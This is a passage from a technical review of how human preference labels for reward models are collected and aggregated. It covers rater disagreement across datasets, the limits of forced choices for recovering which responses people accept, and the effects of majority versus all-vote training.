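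A comparison form can also collect some information about whether responses are acceptable. Raters for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference could answer "Neither response is valid" instead of comparing the two. But Wang and colleagues removed every sample in which any rater chose that answer, so the released comparisons don't show which samples received it.

Ties and ratings also depend on the rater's habits. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares pairwise preferences with ratings in experts' aesthetic judgments. Some annotators never called a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. When they rated items separately, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Counting scores of 4 or more as "acceptable" would therefore apply a different standard to each annotator.

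In the same study, annotators who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers take this as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality, and they may be right. However, a rater who sincerely finds both options good will also disagree with a consensus that one is better.

Strength labels may partly reflect which company employs the raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels from one vendor's raters cluster around "better" in either direction, while those from another vendor's cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the second vendor's prompts were easier.

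### How often raters disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four people compared each pair, and they could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five people scoring each response separately. The researchers treated a one-point gap between a person's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

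Raters' preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs on which every label was a tie or a slight preference, where a rater would most plausibly accept both responses. They are therefore better evidence of how often raters conflict than of how often they would accept both responses.

Strong conflict is less common. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. In most of MultiPref's diverging pairs, the raters on at least one side had at most a slight preference. Those raters could easily have found the other response acceptable too, but they weren't asked whether they did.

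The percentages also depend on the number of raters. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B, and nobody calls a tie. Two raters will disagree 32% of the time, but a group of four will contain both opinions 59% of the time, and a group of five 67% of the time. For this reason, the figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are not directly comparable, and neither is an estimate of how often the wider public is divided.

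Zhang and colleagues also sorted diverging pairs by apparent cause. They developed ten categories from 100 pairs per dataset. To check consistency, three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate (Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pair can have several causes, so the percentages in each column below add up to about 160%.

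| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
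| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

The underspecified tasks are the best evidence here that a prompt can have several acceptable responses, because Zhang and colleagues define them as cases where the responses address different valid readings. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response was an introduction from a database server and the other displayed a database command prompt. A developer who keeps only the majority's choice labels a response to a valid reading as rejected.

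Differences in style support the same conclusion, though less directly. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Someone who prefers the short answer would probably still find the long one acceptable. When responses differ in errors or safety, a rater who favours one may well reject the other outright. For example, one response about disciplining pets opposed physical punishment, while the other listed acceptable forms of it.

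The researchers inferred all of these causes from the prompts and responses, without asking the raters. Based on the taxonomy, many outvoted responses were probably acceptable to the people who voted against them, but the taxonomy doesn't measure how many.

### Open-ended prompts with 25 raters

Three or four raters are too few to show whether a disagreement reflects an evenly divided public or one dissenter. INFINITY-CHAT, the dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind*, has 25 raters per item. The researchers started by having GPT-4o sort 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4. It classed 26,070 of them (70%) as open-ended, meaning that they allow several valid answers. This suggests that such prompts are common in everyday use, although the figure rests on a model's judgment rather than a count of what people accepted.

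The human labels cover 50 of the open-ended prompts and consist of 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 pairwise labels. The researchers measure how widely the raters' answers spread with Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of raters who chose option $i$. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2.32 bits when raters spread evenly over five options. For both ratings and pairwise labels, the values cluster towards the high end. On some pairs, the raters divided almost evenly among all the options.

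High entropy shows that people answered differently, but not that they accepted several responses. Entropy depends only on the share of raters who chose each score, so it is 1 bit whether half the raters give a response a 5 and half a 4, or half give it a 5 and half a 1. In the first case everyone likes the response, but in the second half of them probably find it unacceptable.

*Artificial Hivemind* also argues that average ratings are often similar across responses, which implies that several can be equally good. But averages can hide disagreement, since a response that everyone scores 3 has the same average as one that half the raters score 1 and half score 5. One more direct measure would use the individual ratings to count how many responses to each prompt most raters score 4 or higher. The cutoff would be arbitrary, and the result would apply only to prompts that researchers had selected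 for being open-ended.

### How the choice of raters changes the winner

Two crowdworkers and two experts who had passed a screening judged each pair of responses in MultiPref. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined how often a developer would get a different label by hiring only one group. In 2,885 of the 10,461 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups still gave different answers in 23.6% of these comparisons and named opposite winners in 9.2%.

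In the remaining 14.4% of pairs, one group called a tie and the other named a winner. A developer who discards ties would drop such a pair when using one group's labels and train on it when using the other's.

The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so most comparisons need a rule for splits within a group. Suppose one expert picks A, the other picks B, and both crowdworkers pick B. If the developer counts the experts' split as a tie, the experts have no winner. If the rule gives A precedence, the experts and crowdworkers disagree, and if it gives B precedence, they agree.

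Jha finds opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on the rule. Two of the rates, 9.2% and 2.5%, describe the same 265 or so comparisons. When every split counts as a tie, only a unanimous group can name a winner, so the count stays the same while the denominator grows from 2,885 to 10,461.

With groups this small, the 9.2% could arise by chance even if experts and crowdworkers have the same preferences. Suppose both groups came from one population in which 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B. When both pairs of raters are unanimous, they will name opposite winners 11% of the time.

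The groups also disagreed roughly as often when the two models differed widely in quality as when they were closely matched. This is only weak evidence against the idea that raters mainly disagree because both responses are equally good. A better model can still write the worse of two particular responses.

Despite these differences, the expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in the same order. A model's rank depends on its win rate over thousands of comparisons, so wins lost in some comparisons are often offset by wins gained in others. Switching from one group's labels to the other's changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The largest gap between neighbouring models was 11.1 points, too wide for these shifts to close.

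The other gaps ranged from 0.8 to 2.9 points, so the order stayed the same partly by luck. Jha estimates that the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping places. For evenly spaced models, he estimates that the chance of at least one changing rank is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and almost 100% with twenty. MultiPref's six models are unevenly spaced, and the same formula gives roughly 60% for their actual gaps.

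A ranking can stay stable even when the data lose alternatives. If a developer marks an accepted response as rejected on one prompt, a different response's win on another prompt does not correct that label. Jha expects the problem to affect reward-model training, which uses the label of each comparison, but he tested only AI judges.

### Which datasets keep individual labels

These analyses require each rater's own label, which many releases do not include. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that major public preference datasets have either one rater per item or one merged label. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, assigns a single participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. The method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needs vote shares, so for one dataset it could use only the small subset of comparisons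 with at least two labels. Even where several people label an item, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that rater identifiers are not reliably available. Without identifiers, nobody can check whether one generous rater accounts for many of the ties.

NVIDIA originally released HelpSteer2 with average scores and excluded samples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues later published the individual labels for HelpSteer2, including the samples NVIDIA had excluded, and for MultiPref. Jha describes HelpSteer2 as containing only aggregated scores, which fits the original release.

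NVIDIA lists individual preferences and reasons from up to three annotators for 40,476 HelpSteer3 samples, but it filters out outlying labels and samples with large disagreement.

This filtering also raises the published agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted $\kappa$ of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.389 for HelpSteer2 when they included every label. The datasets differ in their prompts, raters and label formats, so filtering can't account for the whole gap. But Wang and colleagues list it among the reasons for their high figure, so that figure is poor evidence that raters seldom differ.

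*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a larger recent dataset from Meta. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses. Raters chose one favourite out of four, so the data don't record which of the others they would have accepted.

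Preference data also depend on which responses raters see. In the same study, when four responses were sampled from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of sets, according to an AI judge. Asking the model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. Raters can't accept a response they never see, and if the four responses are nearly identical, many of their choices will be arbitrary.

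OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to recording which responses people accept. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked four responses to prompts about contested values. The public data include each person's ranking, which can include ties, and the responses that person flagged as unacceptable for safety reasons or very poor quality.

One prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. Fourteen people judged the responses, and one of them ranked A and B joint first.

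| Response | Ranked first alone | Not flagged as unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A: weighs several considerations | 7 | 13 |
| B: stresses personal freedom | 5 | 13 |
| C: defends beef as cultural heritage | 1 | 10 |
| D: says people should stop | 0 | 5 |

A developer who kept only the favourite response would train on A and could label B "rejected", although only one person objected to B. That person objected to all four responses, for a reason that had little to do with any of them. Only one person ranked C first, but ten of the fourteen did not object to it.

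A rater may leave a response unflagged without accepting it. Raters flagged something in only 4,901 of the dataset's 18,384 assessments, so counting every unflagged response as accepted would probably overstate acceptance. OpenAI also wrote the responses to represent different points of view, and the prompts concern topics on which people disagree. Even so, counting unflagged responses over all the prompts would be a useful check on the 79% from Malaysia, since the count would include far more raters per prompt.

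### Labels without a stable preference

Some disagreement may reflect no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research on how people answer surveys. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, giving what psychologists call non-attitudes. They also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If many labels arise this way, the raters who chose the losing response in a split vote may not have really preferred it, and a developer who keeps every rater's choice is mostly keeping noise.

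To test for this, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people in PRISM who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of ratings. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A willingness to accept several responses can't explain this, because the person was scoring one response each time.

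Of 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures, such as careless reading, and only 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends partly on the subject. An inconsistent rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about.

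Averaging over more people does not necessarily remove the problem. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A count of majority-accepted responses could be just as sensitive to who takes part. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, but have not yet tested, that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction, which would make even close agreement misleading.

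The two explanations predict different behaviour when people answer again. Someone who accepts both A and B may switch between them in a forced choice, but should still accept both when asked about each separately. Someone without an opinion should give inconsistent answers in both tasks. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where 68.0% of choices stayed the same, cannot distinguish the two explanations because participants only compared responses. They could answer "about the same", and a move from a preference to that answer counted as a change. Some of the 32% of choices that changed may therefore have come from people who decided on reflection that both responses were equally good.

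Ghafouri and colleagues had to work with PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used preference datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person. For most of the disagreement in existing data, nobody can yet tell how much comes from people who would accept either response and how much from people with no settled view of either.

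## What can be proved about recovering accepted responses from a single choice

Suppose two groups of raters compare responses A and B, and every rater is careful and has a settled opinion. In the flexible group, everyone accepts both responses and slightly prefers A. In the strict group, everyone accepts A and rejects B. If a developer asks for a single choice, everyone in both groups picks A.

B's acceptance share is 100% in the flexible group and 0% in the strict one, yet the votes are identical. No calculation based on these votes can tell the groups apart, because it gives the same result for both. A better loss function doesn't help, and neither do more raters, since each new rater only adds another vote for A.

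### Choices and response sets

Guerdan and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a single item, they write the relation between forced choices and response sets as

$$O = F\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ lists the share of raters who hold each possible response set, and $O$ lists the share who pick each option when they must choose one. $F$ is a table of probabilities linking the two, with one column for each response set. Each column gives the chance that a rater with that set picks each option.

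With two responses, and leaving aside raters who accept neither, a rater can accept only A, only B, or both. If $f$ is the probability that a rater who accepts both picks A, the relation becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} O_A \\ O_B \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & f \\ 0 & 1 & 1-f \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta_{\text{only A}} \\ \theta_{\text{only B}} \\ \theta_{\text{both}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

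The theorem assumes that raters make no mistakes and that, on a given item, all raters with the same response set choose with the same probabilities. Under these assumptions, a researcher can recover $\theta$ from $O$ if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every response set a rater might hold has its own option on the form.

The proof is a matter of counting equations. The last column of the table is $f$ times the first plus $1-f$ times the second. Raters who accept both responses therefore produce the same votes as a suitable mixture of raters who accept only one. For example, if $f$ is 0.7, all three of these populations split 70% to 30% in favour of A:

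| Accept only A | Accept only B | Accept both | Acceptance share of A | Acceptance share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 35% | 15% | 50% | 85% | 65% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table assumes that the researcher already knows $f$, which forced choices don't reveal either.

The votes still give some information about acceptance, because shares can't be negative. If raters only pick responses they accept, B's acceptance share is at least its vote share, so at least 30% of raters accept B here. Knowing $f$ can also give an upper limit. If raters who accept both choose between them at random ($f = 0.5$), a 70–30 vote means that at most 60% accept B. A unanimous vote for A would rule out any sizeable group of such raters, because about half of them would have picked B. The theorem therefore means that no method works for every possible vote, though a particular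 vote may rule out many possible acceptance shares.

The floor no longer holds if some raters accept neither response, because a forced choice makes them pick one anyway. In *Hidden Consensus*, raters rejected all three responses in only 6 of 321 judgments, so the floor would have nearly held there. It would be much less reliable for a pair of bad responses.

The gap between votes and acceptances also widens with the number of responses. With three responses, a rater could accept any of 7 non-empty sets, but a forced choice offers only 3 options. With four responses, there are 15 sets and 4 options. Hiring more raters makes the estimate of $O$ more precise but adds no equations.

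A form for two responses would fully record which ones a rater accepts if its options were "only A", "only B", "both" and "neither". For three responses it would need eight options, so it is simpler to collect the same information by asking "is this acceptable?" about each response. Adding only a "tie" option isn't enough. Raters in the flexible group accept both responses but prefer A, so most of them would still pick A unless the instructions told them to choose "tie" whenever both were acceptable.

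The theorem comes from work on rating outputs, for example as toxic or not toxic, rather than on choosing among responses. Guerdan and colleagues also discuss pairwise comparisons, but there the options are verdicts such as "win", "tie" and "lose". A rater who finds two of those verdicts reasonable is unsure how the responses compare, which is different from finding both responses acceptable. The algebra still holds if the options are the responses themselves, as in the example above, but the experiments don't show how often people accept a response they didn't choose.

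### What forced choices did to the selection of judge models

Those experiments concern judge models, which are language models that rate other models' outputs in place of people. Developers usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with human ones, and both typically come from forced choices. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models in its final version. Judges selected using standard forced-choice checks performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets. Earlier versions give somewhat different figures.

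The tasks include rating the toxicity of online comments, rating the fluency of summaries, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers measured how well each judge filtered content and estimated how common a property was. A judge can score well on forced choices and still filter or estimate badly if it resolves unclear cases differently from people. For instance, a person and a judge might both find "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment but choose different labels. A forced-choice comparison then counts a disagreement, even though both accept the same labels.

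Judges seem to differ in this way. In an earlier version of the experiments, Guerdan and colleagues asked each judge for both a forced choice and a response set, then estimated how often a judge that picked the negative option also considered the positive one reasonable. For summary fluency, the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges.

The researchers simulated the human response sets because the datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed a probability that a person who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had estimated for the judges. The 31% therefore shows how much damage forced choices could do in the worst case, if people resolve unclear cases in these ways. In the earlier version, when the assumed probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, one measure that used the full distribution of forced choices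 did almost as well as response sets.

Guerdan and colleagues also propose a way to use forced-choice data that developers have already collected. A small sample of raters gives both a forced choice and a response set, and the researcher uses this sample to estimate the probability of each response set given each forced choice. The researcher then applies these probabilities to the remaining forced choices to estimate $\theta$. In the simulations, this worked almost as well as knowing the probabilities exactly.

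That success depends on using the same probabilities for every item in a task, as the simulations also did when generating the human data. Real prompts may vary more. Among raters who pick A, the share who also accept B is 100% in the flexible group and 0% in the strict one, so an average of 50% would be wrong for both. A random sample of paired answers could still show how often people accept the losing response across a whole dataset, but it couldn't identify the prompts on which they do.

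### What a majority label removes from a split vote

When several raters judge the same pair, their votes at least show how divided they were. Majority voting discards that information too, and we can work out its effect on the scores from the Bradley–Terry loss.

Let $L(d)$ be that loss averaged over all the votes, where $p$ is A's vote share and $d$ is A's lead over B in score. It makes no difference whether the developer trains on the vote share or enters each vote as a separate example, because the average is the same. Differentiating gives

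$$L'(d) = \sigma(d) - p.$$

If the model's predicted probability $\sigma(d)$ is below the vote share, the loss falls as the gap grows. Once the prediction exceeds the vote share, the loss rises again. The lowest point is therefore where $\sigma(d) = p$, or

$$d^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This quantity is the log-odds of the vote share. With a majority label, the derivative becomes $\sigma(d) - 1$, which is negative for every finite gap $d$, so a split vote has the same effect as a unanimous one.

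| Vote | Best gap with every vote kept | Best gap with a majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.41 | No limit |
| 2 to 1 | 0.69 | No limit |
| 4 to 1 | 1.39 | No limit |
| 9 to 1 | 2.20 | No limit |
| Unanimous | No limit | No limit |

In practice the gap stays finite, because training stops and a reward model that scores similar prompts alike can't fit all their labels when they conflict. Suppose that two-thirds of people prefer the same kind of response on thousands of similar prompts. With three raters per prompt, the majority will prefer it on about 20/27 of the prompts, or 74%. The best-fitting gap for the majority labels is then $\ln(20/7)$, or about 1.05, compared with $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for individual raters' labels.

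With five raters per prompt, the best gap is 1.33, and with 25 it is about 3.1. More raters make each label more likely to match what most people prefer, but they also make the reward model exaggerate the size of the majority. If the developer keeps every vote, the best gap stays at 0.69 however many raters there are.

Keeping the votes preserves a lower bound on the share of raters who accept a response, though it doesn't recover the accepted responses themselves. A gap of 0.69 corresponds to one-third of raters preferring B, so if raters only picked responses they accept, at least one-third accept B. Under majority labels, the size of the gap no longer corresponds to a share of raters.

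### The case for majority labels

Majority labels can still be better for identifying the winner. The argument comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision and evaluates voting rules by axioms, the properties a good rule should satisfy.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours from best to worst. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. The colours could also be responses to a prompt.

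Four common axioms apply to this example:

- Pareto optimality requires red to rank above green, because all five people prefer it.
- Majority consistency requires blue to come first, because three of the five rank it first.
- Condorcet consistency also requires blue to come first, because a majority prefers it to each of the other colours.
- Pairwise majority consistency requires the full order blue, red, green, because a majority agrees with that order on every pair.

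A reward model trained on every vote ranks red first. In the five people's pairwise comparisons, red wins seven times, blue six times and green twice. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss ranks options by their number of wins, known as the Borda count, when the model can give each option any score and people compare every pair equally often. At the lowest loss, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so an option with more wins has a higher score.

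Here the best scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although only 40% do, because red's unanimous win over green has raised red's score. A single scale can't fit all three votes.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the developer can fix this if every rater ranks all the responses. Replacing the votes on each pair with a majority label makes training satisfy all four axioms. The model then ranks each response by how many others it beats in majority votes, which is known as the Copeland rule. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none.

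This works because the scores can be pushed apart without limit. Blue's score can keep rising above red's, and red's above green's, because there are no conflicting votes to stop them. The labels that put the right response first therefore do so by recording a 3-to-2 win the same way as a 5-to-0 win.

Xiao and colleagues also use the result to explain why ordinary reward models perform well despite failing several axioms. In their view, developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, since a second would double the cost. With one label, each pair's vote is unanimous, and they prove that the usual training then satisfies Condorcet and pairwise majority consistency. They call this success "largely incidental" and recommend majority labels for developers who collect several votes per pair.

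With one rater per pair, however, the "majority" is just that rater's choice. Suppose a developer asks one person from the colour example about each pair, choosing each person independently at random. Blue beats red and green with probability 0.6 each, so it beats both only 36% of the time. Red beats both 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle: blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue. The theorem guarantees that the reward model will match the recorded labels, but those labels are more likely to put red first than blue, the colour most people rank first.

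When majority votes form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that even with three raters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes reward-based alignment as "statistically fragile" because of such cycles. Cycles should be less of a problem with only three responses. If three raters each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

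Xiao and colleagues also assume in their proofs that every rater strictly prefers one response, and they allow ties to be broken arbitrarily. That is reasonable for studying rankings, but it removes from the analysis the raters who find two responses equally good.

### When responses share features

These guarantees also assume that the reward model can score each response independently. Real reward models have to score responses outside their training data, so they rely on features that responses share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, training on every vote can violate even Pareto optimality, with the Bradley–Terry loss and with a broad family of similar losses.

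The proof uses abstract numbers, but the features could be detail and warmth. Response P has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, Q has 1 of each, and R has neither. Three-quarters of raters like both features, especially warmth, and rank the responses P, Q, R. The other quarter dislikes detail, doesn't care about warmth, and ranks them R, Q, P.

Now add R′, a near-copy of R with very slightly less detail and an even smaller increase in warmth. Everyone prefers R′ to R, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed.

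Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss on the votes for P, Q and R gives detail a weight of about 0.76 and warmth a weight of zero. R′ has less detail than R, so it scores lower. Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of P and Q, and prove that if the copies are close enough to the originals, the unanimous vote for R′ is too weak to change this order, because the larger differences between the other responses determine the weights.

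Majority labels help only partly in this setting. Ge and colleagues prove that these labels restore pairwise majority consistency whenever some choice of weights can produce the majority's ranking. They also prove that no rule that uses only majority labels can always satisfy Pareto optimality. Such a rule can't distinguish a unanimous vote from a narrow one, so when the features force it to contradict some majority, it may contradict a unanimous one.

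| | Training on every vote | Training on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Each response can have any score | Satisfies Pareto optimality but not the three majority axioms | Satisfies all four axioms |
| Scores are weighted sums of fixed features | Fails Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency | Satisfies pairwise majority consistency but fails Pareto optimality |

Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that satisfies both axioms in the second row. It uses the majority's choice on each pair and a record of which choices were unanimous. So even a standard based only on rankings can require information that majority labels leave out.

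A modern reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum in its last layer, but training can change the features in that sum. It is therefore more flexible than the model in the second row and less flexible than the one in the first. Ge and colleagues present their results as a way to compare rules and don't test how often the failures occur in practice.

### The right winner and the accepted set

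Suppose a developer has a complete, accurate ranking from every rater. A Condorcet-consistent voting rule would then pick the right winner by one reasonable standard. But the rankings still wouldn't determine which responses people accept, because two people with the same ranking can draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in different places.

Each row below is consistent with the same five rankings of red, blue and green.

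| The two who rank red first accept | The three who rank blue first accept | Accept red | Accept blue | Accept green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Red | Blue and red | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Red and green | All three | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| All three | All three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Majority labels rank blue first and green last in every row. In the third row, all five people accept green, but it loses both its comparisons. Red also loses to blue, although everyone accepts red and two people reject blue.

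The second and third rows also make it unclear whether blue should win. A developer who wants to follow the majority's favourite should choose blue, but one who wants to avoid giving anyone an unacceptable response should choose red. The axioms can't settle this because they apply only to rankings.

Xiao and colleagues argue that choosing a winner is not enough for a language model, which can give different responses on different occasions. If three people prefer one response and two prefer another, always giving the majority's choice ignores the other two. They suggest producing the responses 60% and 40% of the time, and call this "preference matching". They prove that votes can be matched this way only if they fit the Bradley–Terry model. When they do fit, ordinary reward training on all the votes recovers the right proportions.

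For the 3-to-2 vote, majority labels push the scores apart without limit, so the matching proportions move towards 100% and 0%. A developer who adopts these labels to satisfy the majority axioms therefore gives up preference matching, even in this simple case with two responses.

Matching the votes is different from matching what people accept. If three of five people choose one response and two choose the other, but all five accept both, a model that always gives either one gives everyone an acceptable answer. If the three accept only their favourite and the other two accept both, a 60–40 split gives those three an unacceptable answer 40% of the time, while always giving the majority's choice gives everyone an acceptable one. So preserving the accepted set doesn't always require more varied responses.

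A developer can record both the winning response and the acceptable ones by asking raters to rank the responses and mark the lowest one they would still accept. The developer can then use the rankings to pick a winner by whichever rule they prefer, and the marks to count how many raters would accept each of the other responses.

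## Reward models trained on majority labels and on all labels

In theory, a reward model trained on every rater's vote should give a small score gap to a pair of responses that raters split on and a large gap to a pair they agree on, while training on majority labels should widen both gaps without limit. But this applies to the best-fitting scores for pairs in the training data. For a new pair, the model has to predict from the text alone whether people will split. Researchers have tested whether it can by changing the labels and keeping the rest of the training fixed. Their data include ties, slight preferences and minority votes, but not which responses the raters would accept.

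### Majority votes and individual votes

The most direct comparison comes from *Diverging Preferences*. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every rater's label as a separate example. They then grouped about 500 held-out pairs per dataset by how the raters had judged them. The table gives the average probability that each Bradley–Terry model assigned to the response it favoured, so no figure can fall below 0.5.

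| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
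| All test pairs | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, training on all the labels lowered the model's confidence on ties, but lowered it even more on agreed preferences, so the difference between the two shrank from 0.12 to 0.09. The amount by which confidence exceeded 0.5 fell by a slightly larger proportion for ties, but a developer still couldn't use the score gap to separate ties from agreed preferences reliably.

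Diverging preferences are the bigger problem. Whether trained on majority labels or on all labels, the reward models were about as confident on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs where the raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard reward models learn to favor one response even when raters are divided.

A second kind of reward model predicts HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores directly. When trained on aggregated scores, it gave an average gap of 0.81 points for agreed preferences, 0.41 for ties and 0.71 for diverging preferences. When trained on all the scores, it gave gaps of 0.68, 0.34 and 0.57. All three gaps shrank by a similar proportion, from 16% to 20%.

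The extra caution still brought the model's average confidence closer to its accuracy. Measured against individual raters' labels, the MultiPref model trained on majority labels picked the preferred response 66.3% of the time, but its average confidence was 76.2%. For the model trained on all labels, both figures were about 65%. However, training on all labels didn't enable the model to predict which pairs would divide raters. This is plausibly because it learned what sways raters on average, such as length, and gave every longer response a similar lead in score.

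*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* repeats the comparison with vote shares and with models of several sizes. Vote shares again produced smaller gaps. Their effect on accuracy was mixed on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. For models trained on MultiPref, accuracy with vote shares was 44.7% against 58.6% with majority labels at 1 billion parameters, 71.7% against 75.9% at 3 billion, and 72.6% against 69.0% at 8 billion. For models trained on HelpSteer3, vote shares gave higher accuracy at both 1 and 3 billion.

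Vote shares usually improved the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The smallest MultiPref model scored 0.26 with vote shares and 0.31 with majority labels, both worse than a constant 50%. It looked better calibrated with vote shares, even though it picked the right response less often. The advantage was more convincing at 8 billion parameters, where the scores were 0.20 with vote shares and 0.24 with majority labels, both below 0.25.

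A single reward model can't satisfy raters who want opposite things, even if it is trained on every label. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups that favoured concise, detailed or technical responses. One reward model trained on all their choices predicted 46.9% of held-out choices correctly, while separate models for clusters of similar preferences reached 67.9%. The simulation has only 971 comparisons, and the conflict between the groups is built in. The paper calls one group the majority, but each group has 20 raters, so the result is weak evidence about how real minorities fare.

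### Predicting a spread of scores

A score gap of zero between two responses could mean that all raters find them equally good, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. To separate these cases, Zhang and colleagues trained a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of one number.

1. For each response, the model outputs a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Together they describe a bell curve of the scores that different raters might give.
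2. For a pair, the difference between the two scores also follows a bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

Here $\rho$ accounts for a rater's tendency to score similar responses alike. During training, $\rho$ equals the share of raters who called a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant.

3. Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a label. Anything between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and 1.5 or more as a significant one. The same cut-offs apply to B on the negative side. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of raters who give that label.
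4. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares are as close as possible to the actual ones.
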